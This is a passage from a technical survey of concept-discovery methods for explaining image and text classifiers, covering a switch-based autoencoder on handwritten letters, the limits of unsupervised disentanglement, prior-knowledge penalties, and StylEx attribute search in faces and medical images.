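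The method still partly assumes independence, because L_VAE pulls each switch separately towards a fixed probability. Tran and colleagues estimate how often the switches occur together, but not which concepts cause which others. Bjøru and colleagues model such causal links for concepts that people have named in advance. In the switch model, flipping one switch leaves the others unchanged, so it measures a direct effect.

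### Three strokes for six letters

The main experiment uses the letters A to F from EMNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten characters. After training with three switches, Tran and colleagues looked at what changed when they flipped each one. One switch added or removed a bottom stroke, another a middle stroke and another a right stroke. The edits they report fit the following code:

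| Letter | Bottom stroke | Middle stroke | Right stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | on | on |
| B | on | on | on |
| C | on | off | off |
| D | on | off | on |
| E | on | on | off |
| F | off | on | off |

The explanation of E follows from the table, because flipping any one of E's switches gives the code for F, C or B. The bottom stroke also separates A from B.

The variants worked largely as intended. When the bottom stroke was switched on, changing its variant changed its length. The middle stroke's variant also controlled length, and the right stroke's variant controlled shape. Two of the global variants changed the width and slant of the whole letter. None of these changes had much effect on the classifier's output.

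The table also shows that the strokes are far from independent. If all six letters are equally common, two thirds of them have a bottom stroke, two thirds have a middle stroke and half have a right stroke. Independent switches with these frequencies would produce B and E twice as often as any other letter. They would also produce a shape with neither a bottom nor a middle stroke one ninth of the time, although none of the six letters lacks both.

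Removing the bottom stroke from a C leaves a shape that is none of the six letters. The classifier has no label for "none of these", so it must give the shape one of the six labels. That label shows how the classifier behaves, but it doesn't help a user complete the sentence "this letter is a C because…".

### Graphs of class transitions

The flipped pictures explain individual letters. To summarise a switch's effect on a whole class, Tran and colleagues count how often setting it changes one label to another. Let x̂ be the reconstruction of image x, and let X_u be the images whose reconstructions the classifier f labels u. The transition probability from u to v for concept i is

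w(u → v; γᵢ = d) = share of images in X_u for which f labels the reconstruction v after do(γᵢ = d).

Here d is 1 for turning the concept on and 0 for turning it off. If removing the bottom stroke turned 90 of 100 Es into Fs, the transition probability from E to F would be 0.9.

For each concept, the researchers draw a graph with one node per class. Solid arrows show transitions caused by turning the concept on, dashed arrows show transitions caused by turning it off, and thicker arrows mean higher probabilities. They leave out arrows below 0.1, so a change that affects less than a tenth of a class may not appear in the graph. *OCCAM* also combines effects measured on single images into relations between concepts and classes, but it only removes concepts, whereas a switch can also add them.

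This kind of graph makes it easy to see whether a concept separates one pair of classes or affects many. It also shows effects that an average would hide. In the exclusive-or example, the average effect of each switch is zero, but the transition graph would show an arrow in each direction.

### Training with and without the causal term

The other experiments, with two switches for each dataset, used the handwritten digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 from MNIST and three classes from Fashion-MNIST: T-shirts or tops, dresses and coats. One of the concepts Tran and colleagues found for the digits was a top stroke, which separates 7 from 1.

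They tested the causal term by training the model on the digits ten times in each of three settings: with the causal term and the estimated p\*(γ); with the causal term and the autoencoder's fixed, independent switch probabilities; and without the causal term. All three included the penalties for interpretability.

Without the causal term, the method failed to find concepts that affected the classifier's output. With the fixed probabilities, some runs had a high estimated information flow even though flipping the switches rarely changed the label. With p\*(γ), the estimated flow agreed better with the observed changes. This would be expected if training exploits combinations that rarely occur in the data.

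The experiment is good evidence that the causal term matters, because nothing else in the model changed. It is weaker evidence of how much the term helps, because the researchers plot the runs without stating the values. A comparison with variational sparse coding on the letters also suggests that the term matters. That model also has switches, but turning off the ones most active for E did not give a useful explanation.

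### Total transition effect

To measure how much a set of concepts changes the labels, Tran and colleagues define the total transition effect, or TTE. It adds up the transition probabilities and divides by the number of concepts:

TTE = (1/M) · Σᵢ Σ over u, v of [ w(u → v; γᵢ = 1) + w(u → v; γᵢ = 0) ].

As printed, the sum covers all pairs of classes, including those where u and v are the same, so it can't measure the effect of the switches. Every image in X_u receives some label after the intervention, so for a given u and switch setting, the transition probabilities add up to 1. With T classes and two settings, each concept contributes 2T, so the average over the concepts is also 2T. The TTE would always be 12 for the letters and 8 for the digits.

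The measure works if the sum counts only changed labels, leaving out pairs of the same class. The researchers presumably calculated it this way, because their values differ between runs. A set of useless switches then has a TTE of 0. The maximum is T, because an image already has one of each switch's two settings, and only the other can change its label. For the letters, the TTE can range from 0 to 6.

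Tran and colleagues consider the TTE more direct and easier for users to understand than information flow. It uses images from the dataset instead of random codes, and opposite changes don't cancel out. But it gives every class the same weight, even rare ones, and treats all label changes as equally valuable. A switch that turned every 4, 7 and 9 into a 1 would add at least 3 to the sum, while a top stroke that only changed 7 to 1 and 1 to 7 would add 2. The researchers found a switch like the first when they trained without the interpretability penalties, and it did not explain why an image is a 1.

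### Many codes with the same information flow

The information flow has a similar limitation. If each of the six letters has its own combination of switches and the classifier is certain about every picture, the switches determine the label. If the letters are also equally common, the flow reaches its maximum of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The stroke code in the table reaches this maximum, but so does any other code that gives each letter a different combination.

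There are 420 such codes, counting those that differ only in the order of the switches or in which setting means "on" as the same. In most of them, flipping some switch would turn one letter into another that differs by several strokes. The causal term gives the stroke code no advantage over these, so any advantage has to come from the reconstruction term, the design of the decoder or the interpretability penalties.

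The number of switches contributes to the problem. Two switches can distinguish at most four classes, and three at most eight. Tran and colleagues used three switches for six letters, two for four digits and two for three kinds of clothing, the smallest possible number in each case. With more switches, the model might have used two for one stroke or left one unused, while fewer would have forced some classes to share a combination. The user has to choose the number before seeing the concepts, and the right choice is unlikely to be obvious for a classifier with hundreds of classes.

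### Reconstructions and other limits

Both the transition graphs and the TTE describe how the classifier responds to reconstructions rather than to the original images. X_u contains the images whose reconstructions receive the label u, even if the originals received another label. If the autoencoder blurred the middle stroke of an E so much that the classifier labelled the reconstruction C, the image would count as a C.

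Comparing the labels of the original images with those of their reconstructions would show how often this happens. Even if all the labels matched, the estimated effects could still be the wrong size. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, effects estimated by encoding real images were only about half the true effects. Tran and colleagues do not know the true effects of the strokes, so they cannot make the same comparison.

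All the images are small and greyscale, with one centred object on a plain background, so a simple decoder can add a stroke by making some pixels brighter. In colour photographs, a switch for "wheels" would have to draw wheels with the right size, angle and lighting, and fill in the background when it removes them.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that interpretable concepts may be harder to obtain in more complicated domains, and they leave medical images, text and tables to future work. They also note that yes-or-no concepts may be a poor fit for properties such as colour or length. If a classifier separates ripe from unripe fruit by shade, for instance, its decision doesn't depend on whether a particular part of the fruit is present. A yes-or-no concept could represent "redder than some threshold", but it would hide the gradual change that a continuous factor shows.

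### Independent or related concepts in later work

*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the search for concepts to several classifiers that predict different things about the same images. A variational autoencoder learns one set of concepts for all the classifiers, and a table of zeros and ones records which concepts each classifier needs. A small decision tree then predicts each classifier's output from those concepts. The tree gives users rules they can read, which the switch model doesn't.

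Pan and colleagues, by contrast, penalize correlation between concepts. Their loss includes the total correlation, which is zero only if the concepts are independent in the data. For six equally common letters, the stroke code has a total correlation of about 0.25 bits, so a penalty of this kind would push the model away from it. The penalty also discourages two concepts from representing the same thing. It suits properties that vary independently, but it can break up concepts that occur together because of how the classes are made.

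Other methods allow both. *CausalVAE* passes independent noise through a layer that turns it into causally related concepts. Tran and colleagues could not use this approach, because it requires a causal graph or labels for the concepts.

*Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) separates independent factors from the concepts built on them. In its example, the factors of a simple picture include shape and position. The concept needed to detect a heart on the left combines shape with horizontal position, while the one needed to detect a heart in the top half combines shape with vertical position. The factors stay the same, but the concepts change with the task and can be correlated because they share a factor.

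This clearly explains why concepts can be related even if the underlying factors are not. However, Sinha and colleagues need labels for the factors, because learning the factors from images alone has no unique solution. Their model also learns to perform the task through its concepts, so it doesn't explain a classifier that someone else has trained.

### Causal terms for internal activations

Some methods that work inside the classifier also train concepts to affect the output. *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention* (Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues, 2022) uses a discrete autoencoder, intervenes on a classifier's hidden layers and visualises the result. It applies this method to photographs of celebrities to reveal biases. *TraNCE* (2025) uses a variational autoencoder to find concepts in the activations of an image classifier and illustrates each concept with training images.

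Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, add a causal term to concept discovery for text classifiers. Their example is a film review containing the phrase "hot mess". The word "hot" often accompanies "mess", so a method based on correlation may report weather as a reason for a negative rating, although removing the weather concept wouldn't change the rating. The causal term favours concepts whose removal changes the output. It removes a random set of concepts at each step, so the amount of computation doesn't double with every new concept.

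In one test on synthetic images, they varied how strongly the true concepts were correlated. They measured a concept's importance by leaving it out and checking how much less accurately the remaining concepts reproduced the classifier's predictions. The figures below are averages over the concepts:

| Correlation setting | Change in accuracy with the causal term | Change in accuracy for a method without it |
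|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.4 points | 6.1 points |
| 0.65 | 6.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 0.75 | 12.2 points | 6.0 points |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows with the correlation. But the gap was about the same at the two lower settings, so the trend depends on the result at the highest setting. The measure is also close to what their method was trained to increase.

The improvement they highlight in their introduction calls for similar caution. When they explained how the language model Llama-7B sorts news articles by topic, leaving out a concept changed the accuracy by 27.8 points with the causal term and by 2.8 points without it. But the concepts learned without the term reproduced only 17% of the model's predictions to begin with, compared with 82% for those learned with it, so leaving one out could hardly make the reproduction much worse.

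## Building in what the user already knows

Without the interpretability penalties, Tran and colleagues' model learned the switch that turned 4s, 7s and 9s into 1s, which changed many labels but didn't explain the classifier's decisions. The causal term can't penalize such a switch because it depends only on the labels, not on how the picture changes, so someone has to specify what kind of change counts as a concept.

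### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can recover meaningful factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions. A simple case shows why. Suppose handwritten digits vary only in slant and thickness, and these are independent and follow standard normal distributions. Now define two new factors:

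u = (slant + thickness) / √2 and v = (slant − thickness) / √2.

The factors u and v are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that receives u and v can recover the slant and thickness and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. But changing u alone alters both slant and thickness. The two models fit any number of pictures equally well, so the pictures can't show which pair of factors is meaningful.

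According to the theorem, any two or more independent continuous factors have infinitely many such mixtures in which every new factor depends on every old one. This also holds for distributions that lack the normal's rotational symmetry, such as the uniform distribution.

Adding a classifier can help to separate factors that change the label from factors that don't. But as with the classifier that checks two conditions, the joint information flow is no higher for the meaningful causal factors than for a mixture of them.

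The theorem covers continuous factors, but on/off switches can also be recombined. Suppose one switch controls the middle stroke and another the bottom stroke, and each is on half the time, independently of the other. We can replace the second with a switch that is on when exactly one of the strokes is present. The new pair is also independent and still determines both strokes, but flipping the first switch while holding the new one fixed changes both strokes.

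*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for any structure real data may have. A particular model might therefore favour the meaningful factors on a particular dataset. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, using six methods designed to separate factors and seven datasets with known factors. They scored how closely each learned factor matched a single true one.

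The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Good settings also transferred poorly. The settings that did best on one dataset by one measure matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 54.9% of the time when the researchers drew the dataset and measure again at random. They found no way to identify the good runs without labels.

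### Conditions under which concepts can be recovered

Later researchers have looked for plausible assumptions that guarantee the concepts can be recovered. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) study concepts that correspond to directions in a trained network's activations. If the concepts vary independently and at most one follows a normal distribution, independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, recovers them except for their order and scale.

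Real concepts often occur together, so the paper also offers a condition that allows any dependence between them. Each concept must affect its own set of pixels, as a bird's wings, legs and head do, though the sets can differ from one image to the next. The network must also be unaffected by changes that don't come from the concepts. The method then looks for directions whose gradients point to separate parts of the image.

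Which assumption works better depends on the data. In one test, Leemann and colleagues trained a classifier on computer-generated scenes and scored the recovered concepts from 0 to 1. When the true concepts were uncorrelated, independent component analysis scored 0.65 and the separate-pixels method scored 0.37. When floor colour and background colour were fairly strongly correlated, independent component analysis scored 0.31 and the separate-pixels method scored 0.39. The researchers acknowledge that most real images don't strictly meet the separate-pixels condition.

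In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) instead use differences between classes. For each concept, their condition requires a group of classes in which only one class has the concept and the others together have all the remaining concepts. The letters A to F meet this condition. For the bottom stroke, the group can be B and A, because B has that stroke, while A lacks it but has the middle and right strokes. B and D work for the middle stroke, and B and E for the right stroke.

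However, the theorem assumes continuous concepts that vary independently within each class, so it doesn't guarantee that a model with switches will find the strokes. It also requires a class label for each training image. In Zheng and colleagues' example of the condition failing, "barks" and "furry" describe every dog breed, so comparing breeds can't separate the two concepts. Their theory still allows a model to recover other concepts that differ between classes.

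*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) offers a weaker guarantee. Under the paper's assumptions, a method can recover the concepts of interest up to a linear transformation, even if they depend on the data in a complicated way.

### Two penalties for a pair of pictures

Tran and colleagues let users express their knowledge as a function that scores a pair of pictures, one with a concept off and one with it on. The user doesn't have to name the concept or label any images. In their experiments, the researchers used two such penalties. One discourages large changes, because they expect an interpretable concept to affect only a small part of the input. The other, specific to greyscale images, requires that turning a concept on only adds brightness and turning it off only removes it.

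Let x̂ be the reconstructed picture, x̂′ the picture after flipping one switch, and P the number of pixels. The penalties for that switch are:

- **Size:** (1/P) · Σ |x̂′ₚ − x̂ₚ|, summed over all pixels p.
- **Direction:** the same sum, but only over pixels that become brighter when the switch is turned off or darker when it is turned on.

The paper doesn't specify how to measure the total change in the size penalty, so the formula here uses the sum of absolute differences. Training averages both penalties over the switches. For the letters, the size penalty had a weight of 50 and the direction penalty a weight of 1,000.

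For example, a picture might have four pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. With the concept on, the pixels are (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.0). The table compares four possible effects of turning the switch off.

| Effect of turning the switch off | New pixels | Size | Direction | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a stroke | (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.0) | 0.15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Replaces most of the picture | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.55 | 0.20 | 227.5 |
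| Moves a stroke | (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.6) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 165 |
| Dims the whole picture | (0.45, 0.4, 0.35, 0.0) | 0.30 | 0 | 15 |

Removing the stroke changes one pixel by 0.6, so the size penalty is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15. No pixel becomes brighter, so the direction penalty is zero. Replacing the picture changes three pixels by a total of 2.2, which gives a size penalty of 0.55. One of them becomes brighter by 0.8, which gives a direction penalty of 0.2. With these weights, the total weighted penalty for replacing the picture is about 30 times that for removing the stroke.

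The direction penalty also determines which switch setting means "present". If the stroke appeared when the switch was off, the penalty would be 0.15 instead of zero.

The size penalty measures the total amount of change, not the number of pixels changed. Darkening four pixels by 0.15 each adds the same penalty as darkening one by 0.6, so a faint change across the whole picture can be penalized no more than a clear change in one place. Both penalties are zero for a switch that does nothing, which is why the method also needs the causal term. For the digits, Tran and colleagues raised the weight of the size penalty gradually from 5 to 100, presumably to let the switches acquire an effect before the penalty became strong.

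With the penalties, the two switches for the digits controlled a top stroke and a middle stroke. The researchers report a significant improvement in interpretability and show the concepts found with and without the penalties for all three datasets. But their evidence consists of pictures, which they didn't ask other people to judge.

The penalties also don't satisfy the separate-pixels condition of Leemann and colleagues. They limit what each switch changes, but two switches could still change the same stroke.

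### Agreement between runs

Tran and colleagues warn that each training run can produce different concepts. Because only people can judge whether the concepts are meaningful, a user might keep retraining the model until it happens to produce the ones they like. The researchers consider this a common problem for explanations based on deep generative models.

To measure agreement between runs, they compare the transition probabilities, which are how often each switch changes one label to another. They put all the probabilities from each run into one list and calculate the cosine similarity between two runs' lists, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. Since the order of the switches is arbitrary, they try every order and keep the best match. The average similarity was higher with the penalties than without.

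This comparison included only the four runs out of ten with the largest causal effect, so it shows how well successful runs agree but not how likely a single run is to succeed. Excluding failures makes sense because the lists also include labels that stay the same, so two runs whose switches never changed a label would have a similarity of 1. A user could apply the same selection rule, since measuring the causal effect doesn't require labelled concepts, but would have to train the model ten times.

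The measure also doesn't capture what the concepts look like. Two runs could have identical transition probabilities even if one turns 7s into 1s by erasing the top stroke and the other by redrawing the digit.

Even if every run found the same concepts, that wouldn't prove the classifier uses them. The penalties rule out many solutions, so the runs may agree only because they have fewer concepts to choose from.

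### A few labelled examples

Labels can supply knowledge that is hard to write as a penalty. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on four datasets with known factors. They found that 100 labelled images, at most 0.5% of a dataset, were enough to identify good runs. Replacing each label with a random one 10% of the time, or rounding the labels to five values, made little difference. Adding the labels to the training objective worked better than using them only to choose among finished runs.

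In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) use labels to match named concepts to factors that a model has already learned. For each concept, they fit a regression on all the factors, with a penalty that pushes it to rely on only one. They then choose the best overall matching that gives each concept its own factor.

The number of labels needed provably grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Halving the allowed estimation error takes about four times as many labels. The proof assumes that the model has already separated the factors and that they are not too strongly correlated.

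One test used computer-generated images of objects that varied in position, rotation, colour and lighting. The table shows the share of concepts matched to the wrong factor, averaged over 50 runs.

| Method | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with the penalty | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% |
| Neural networks | 37% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The neural networks made fewer mistakes but took about 100 times as much computing time. A correct match didn't guarantee an accurate concept, since with 100 labels the matched factors explained only about 40% of the variation in the true concepts. On a different dataset, the regression with 100 labels matched every concept correctly with one underlying model but mismatched 20% of them with another, so labels can't fully make up for poorly separated factors.

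Neither study explains a classifier. To explain one, a user would still have to change the labelled factors and observe the classifier's output. The user must also know which concepts to look for in order to label them.

### A causal graph

A causal graph adds knowledge about how concepts affect one another, and Bjøru and colleagues use this knowledge to calculate total effects. Using a graph doesn't reveal new concepts, because people must first decide which concepts to include.

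Their graph also shows that the source of such knowledge can be hard to trace. Bjøru and colleagues let a language model choose the directions of the arrows, but they also required age and gender to be independent, and imposed a conditional independence between smiling and having a big nose. These assumptions about the photographs may be reasonable, but they are not findings about the classifier.

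Bjøru and colleagues calculate ranges from all the rules that fit the data, but they keep the graph's arrows fixed, so the ranges don't include uncertainty about the graph. They note that even experimental data can't fully determine the rules, and that there is no automatic way to check whether a chosen model is reliable.

### A vocabulary in words

A list of words or phrases can restrict an explanation to properties that people can name. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write phrases such as "shade of purple" for each dataset. They then extracted visual concepts from the classifier's activations with CRAFT and used CLIP to measure how well each phrase matched those concepts.

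Next, they trained a simple weighted sum of these matches to imitate the classifier on classes it often confused. This let them find phrases that lowered the score of the correct class or raised the score of a wrong one. An algorithm removed the most harmful phrases, and the researchers retrained the original classifier to imitate the corrected model on the confused classes.

Accuracy rose for all 15 combinations of three classifiers and five datasets. The largest gain was 2.64 percentage points, from 80.92% to 83.56%, and the average gain was about one point. These figures compare the retrained classifiers with the originals, so they don't show how much of the gain came from removing harmful concepts and how much from the extra training. Retraining also changes the classifier, so an explanation of the improved version may not apply to the original.

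The list limits what the method can find. If the classifier relies on a property that no phrase describes, the method must leave it out or attribute its influence to the wrong phrase. A list written by a language model may also reflect that model's biases.

### A person who corrects the concepts

A user can also judge concepts as a system finds them. In *An Iterative Feedback Mechanism for Improving Natural Language Class Descriptions* (2025), six people helped improve the description that a program used to find a type of object in images. In each of three rounds, they saw the ten most relevant concepts and unticked any that seemed irrelevant. The program's average precision was 12.8% higher than with the original description after the first round, 17.4% higher after the second and 16.8% higher after the third.

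All six people removed the same concepts in every round, so the experiment effectively tested only one sequence of corrections and does not show what happens when users disagree.

Corrections can also help with text. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes an earlier system that recommended documents based on concepts. When participants edited the concept values, recommendation accuracy rose by 20–47%.

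These methods assume that users know what they mean by a concept, but they don't always. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) reports interviews with content moderation experts, which found that people often start with a vague idea and refine it as they work. Its system therefore helps users divide a concept into parts, then shows them borderline images to decide on. It was tested in 18 sessions of an hour and a half each. If a user's idea of a concept changes during a session, the system can't treat the user's first answers as a fixed standard.

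Improving a system and explaining it can call for opposite corrections. Removing an irrelevant concept from an object detector improves the detector, but a good explanation of an existing classifier must include any irrelevant concept the classifier uses.

### What prior knowledge can hide

Leemann and colleagues illustrate this danger with a ResNet50 that labelled a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. Their explanation included darkness as a relevant concept, and most of the jack-o'-lantern pictures they inspected had dark backgrounds. A user who rejected "darkness" because it isn't part of a jack-o'-lantern would have removed the cause of the error from the explanation.

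A penalty can have the same effect without anyone noticing. In the four-pixel example, the penalty for dimming the picture was twice the penalty for removing a stroke. The difference could be much larger in a full-size photograph, where dimming changes nearly every pixel and removing a small part changes only a few. The penalty for moving a stroke was 22 times the penalty for removing it, because moving it makes some pixels darker and others brighter. The penalties therefore disfavor concepts such as position or slant, even if the classifier relies on them.

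The concepts people choose may also not be the most useful ones for a model. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* cites a study in which the concepts people identified varied widely. A model did worse on its tasks with these concepts than with those it had identified itself. Bjøru and colleagues warn that explanations may seem easier to understand when they match what people expect, and that choosing them for this reason introduces bias.

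One reply is that every method must make assumptions. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues rules out a neutral search, and their experiments show that without explicit knowledge, the result may depend heavily on the random seed. Writing the assumption as a penalty at least lets others see and change it.

Prior knowledge also can't make the classifier respond to an edit. If erasing the top stroke of a 7 changes the classifier's output to 1, that effect is real whatever penalty led the method to the stroke, provided the edit changed nothing else. Leaving out something important is therefore a greater risk for the explanation than reporting an effect that doesn't exist.

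Users can look for omissions by training the model with and without the penalties, as Tran and colleagues did. If the switches have a much larger effect without the penalties, the penalties may be excluding something the classifier uses. But this comparison can be hard to interpret. With the digits, the switch with the large effect merely replaced one digit with another. Dropping one penalty at a time would be more informative, and each setting needs several runs because results differ between seeds.

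Another check is completeness, meaning how well the concepts predict the classifier's output. If they predict it poorly, a concept is probably missing, though this check doesn't show which. Accurate predictions are less conclusive, for the reason Rudin gave about COMPAS. If nearly all the test pictures of jack-o'-lanterns are dark, "carved pumpkin" could predict the label well even if the classifier was responding to the darkness.

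## Changing one attribute at a time in realistic images

Tran and colleagues' switches work on small greyscale pictures. For faces and medical photographs, which contain finer detail, researchers have used StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. It converts its code into a long list of numbers called style coordinates, which control how each layer of the network draws the picture. In 2020, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman found that a single style coordinate often controls a single attribute of the image.

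*Explaining in Style* describes StylEx, a Google system that uses these coordinates to explain a classifier. StylEx trains a StyleGAN2 to preserve the classifier's output, then searches for the coordinates that change that output.

### A generator that keeps the classifier's output intact

StylEx adds an encoder, which turns a photograph x into a code. It attaches the classifier's output C(x) to the code, calculates the style coordinates from both, and generates a copy x′. Training minimises the sum of four losses:

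- The adversarial loss rewards realistic images.
- A regularisation term comes from StyleGAN2 itself.
- The reconstruction loss compares x′ with x pixel by pixel and by a measure of visual similarity. It also compares their codes.
- The classifier loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between C(x′) and C(x), which is zero when the classifier gives both images the same output.

Training uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the generator but leaves the classifier fixed. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues train their causal factors to change the classifier's output. StylEx only requires the reconstructed image to keep the original image's output, and searches for influential coordinates after training.

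The classifier loss matters most when the classes differ in small details. One of the classifiers detects diabetic macular edema, a swelling in the centre of the retina. Suppose the signs of disease cover 1% of a photograph, and the copy leaves them out, which changes those pixels by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average pixel error then rises by only 0.003. The copy also looks like a real, healthy retina, so the adversarial loss hardly penalises the omission. But if the classifier's probability of disease falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the classifier loss is about 1.76 nats.

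When the researchers trained the generator without the classifier, every retina it produced fell into the "healthy" class. If a generator hasn't learned to draw signs of disease, a search can't find a coordinate that adds them.

### The AttFind search

The search algorithm, AttFind, looks for changes that make a class y more likely. It starts with images that the classifier assigns to other classes:

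1. Shift each style coordinate up and down in every image, generate the pictures and record how much the classifier's score for y changes.
2. Average the changes over the images. Discard a coordinate if shifting it either way raises the average score.
3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Remove the images whose score this change raised by more than a threshold.
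5. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left or the list has reached a chosen length.

This search needs only the classifier's scores. For example, suppose we want to know what would make four cat pictures look like dogs to a classifier, and the threshold is 1. The table shows made-up changes in the "dog" score.

| Change | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
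| Open the mouth | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Fold the ears down | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Enlarge the pupils | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.75 |

AttFind first selects the open mouth and removes cats 1 and 2. For the other two cats, the pupils have an average effect of 1.3 and the ears only 0.2, so it selects the pupils next. The search then stops because no images remain. The selected attributes explain different images, but they don't include the ears, which strongly affect the classifier's score for half the cats. An attribute missing from the list may therefore still affect the classifier's score.

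The rule in step 2 can also exclude real effects. If a classifier computes an exclusive-or of two attributes, the images with output 0 have either both attributes or neither. Adding the first attribute raises the output for images with neither, and removing it raises the output for images with both. Both directions raise the average, so AttFind discards the attribute.

To explain the classifier's decision on a single image, a user can rank the selected coordinates by their effect on that decision. If no single change flips the label, a greedy search adds one change at a time. In one example, three changes to a picture of a diseased leaf each had a small effect, but together they changed the label to "healthy".

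### How often the edits changed the label

The researchers tested StylEx on classifiers that were at least 95% accurate. For each classifier, they took 1,000 random images and measured how many changed class when they altered up to ten attributes together. They compared StylEx with the same search on a generator trained without the classifier. They also tried Wu and colleagues' selection method, which looks for coordinates whose values differ between the classes.

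| Classifier | StylEx | Generator trained without the classifier | Selection method of Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Training with the classifier was crucial for retinal images but made almost no difference for faces, presumably because a generator has to draw glasses and wrinkles to produce convincing faces. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten changes were usually too few to flip the classifier's decision, but 40 changes flipped it for 94% of the images.

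A user study tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute changing. They then chose which of two further animations showed the same attribute, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Classifier | StylEx | Selection method of Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Perceived age | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 0.92 | 0.91 |
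| Cats and dogs | 0.93 | 0.65 |

The two methods did equally well on leaves, but Wu and colleagues' attributes rarely changed the classifier's label there. Another group of participants described attributes of faces, cats and dogs in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx attributes, the descriptions all had at least one word in common. Everyone used "glasses" for the attribute with the largest effect on perceived age. People had to name these attributes, while later systems use language models to do so.

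### What experts saw in medical images

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to eight classifiers of eye photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Some of the classifiers predicted things that doctors don't normally read from such images, such as whether a person smokes. The researchers ranked attributes by how often a fixed shift changed the prediction by more than 0.15. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and machine learning engineers then looked at images with each attribute increased and decreased, and discussed what the attribute was and why it might help the classifier.

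| Attribute | Prediction it made more likely | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Spokes in the lens of the eye | Cataract | Known sign |
| Wider retinal veins | Smoker | Known association |
| Enlarged left ventricle | Abnormal chest X-ray | Known sign |
| Paler eyelid margin | High blood sugar | Possibly a gland disease that is more common in diabetes |
| Thicker eyeliner | Low haemoglobin | Probably a result of who wears makeup |
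| Different X-ray exposure | Abnormal chest X-ray | Possibly a result of portable machines, often used for sicker patients |

The known signs serve as a check on the method, which would be of little use if it missed them. The eyelid result may be a new medical finding, but it would need its own study. The eyeliner result suggests a problem with the data. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the eyeliner attribute also raised the classifier's prediction that the person was female.

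Lang and colleagues call eyeliner a confounder because it is associated with low haemoglobin but is not a medical sign of it. Adding eyeliner changed the classifier's output, so the classifier responds to eyeliner, provided the edit changed nothing else. Sky in pictures of planes is a confounding concept in a different sense, because a classifier may ignore it.

The panel's explanations were harder to establish than the effects. In a model that predicted race from chest X-rays, a higher collarbone made the prediction "Black" less likely. A high collarbone is typical of X-rays taken at a hospital bed, and Black patients are hospitalised more often, so the panel had expected the opposite effect. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a summary with the same title, report that the proportions of racial groups in this dataset differed between bedside and standing X-rays, in a direction consistent with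 the collarbone's effect. Without this check, the panel's general knowledge would have suggested the wrong explanation.

A pale ring around the cornea produced a similar surprise. The ring becomes more common with age, and blood sugar also tends to rise with age, but the ring made the classifier less likely to predict high blood sugar. The panel suspected that the screening programme behind the data had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, leaving older people who were unusually healthy.

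The researchers meant to study only classifiers that scored roughly 0.8 or more at ranking positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is chance). Two of the eight, for smoking and high blood sugar, scored only about 0.7. An attribute may still reveal what these two classifiers use, but it is weaker evidence about the disease.

Experts could see some of the changes but could not describe or explain them. StyleGAN also needs a lot of data and computing power, and works best when all the images have a similar layout. For example, Lang and colleagues expect it to perform poorly on photographs of skin taken from various angles and distances. Diffusion models handle varied scenes better.

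### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

To edit a photograph with a diffusion model, one adds only moderate noise, so that the layout survives while details can change. At step t of the removal, the model receives a noisy picture xₜ and predicts the noise ε in it. To steer the result towards a class y, one can replace the prediction with

ε̂ = ε(xₜ) − √(1 − aₜ) · ∇ log p(y | xₜ),

where aₜ falls from about 1 to about 0 as the noise increases. Subtracting the gradient from the predicted noise means that denoising also makes the classifier find y more likely.

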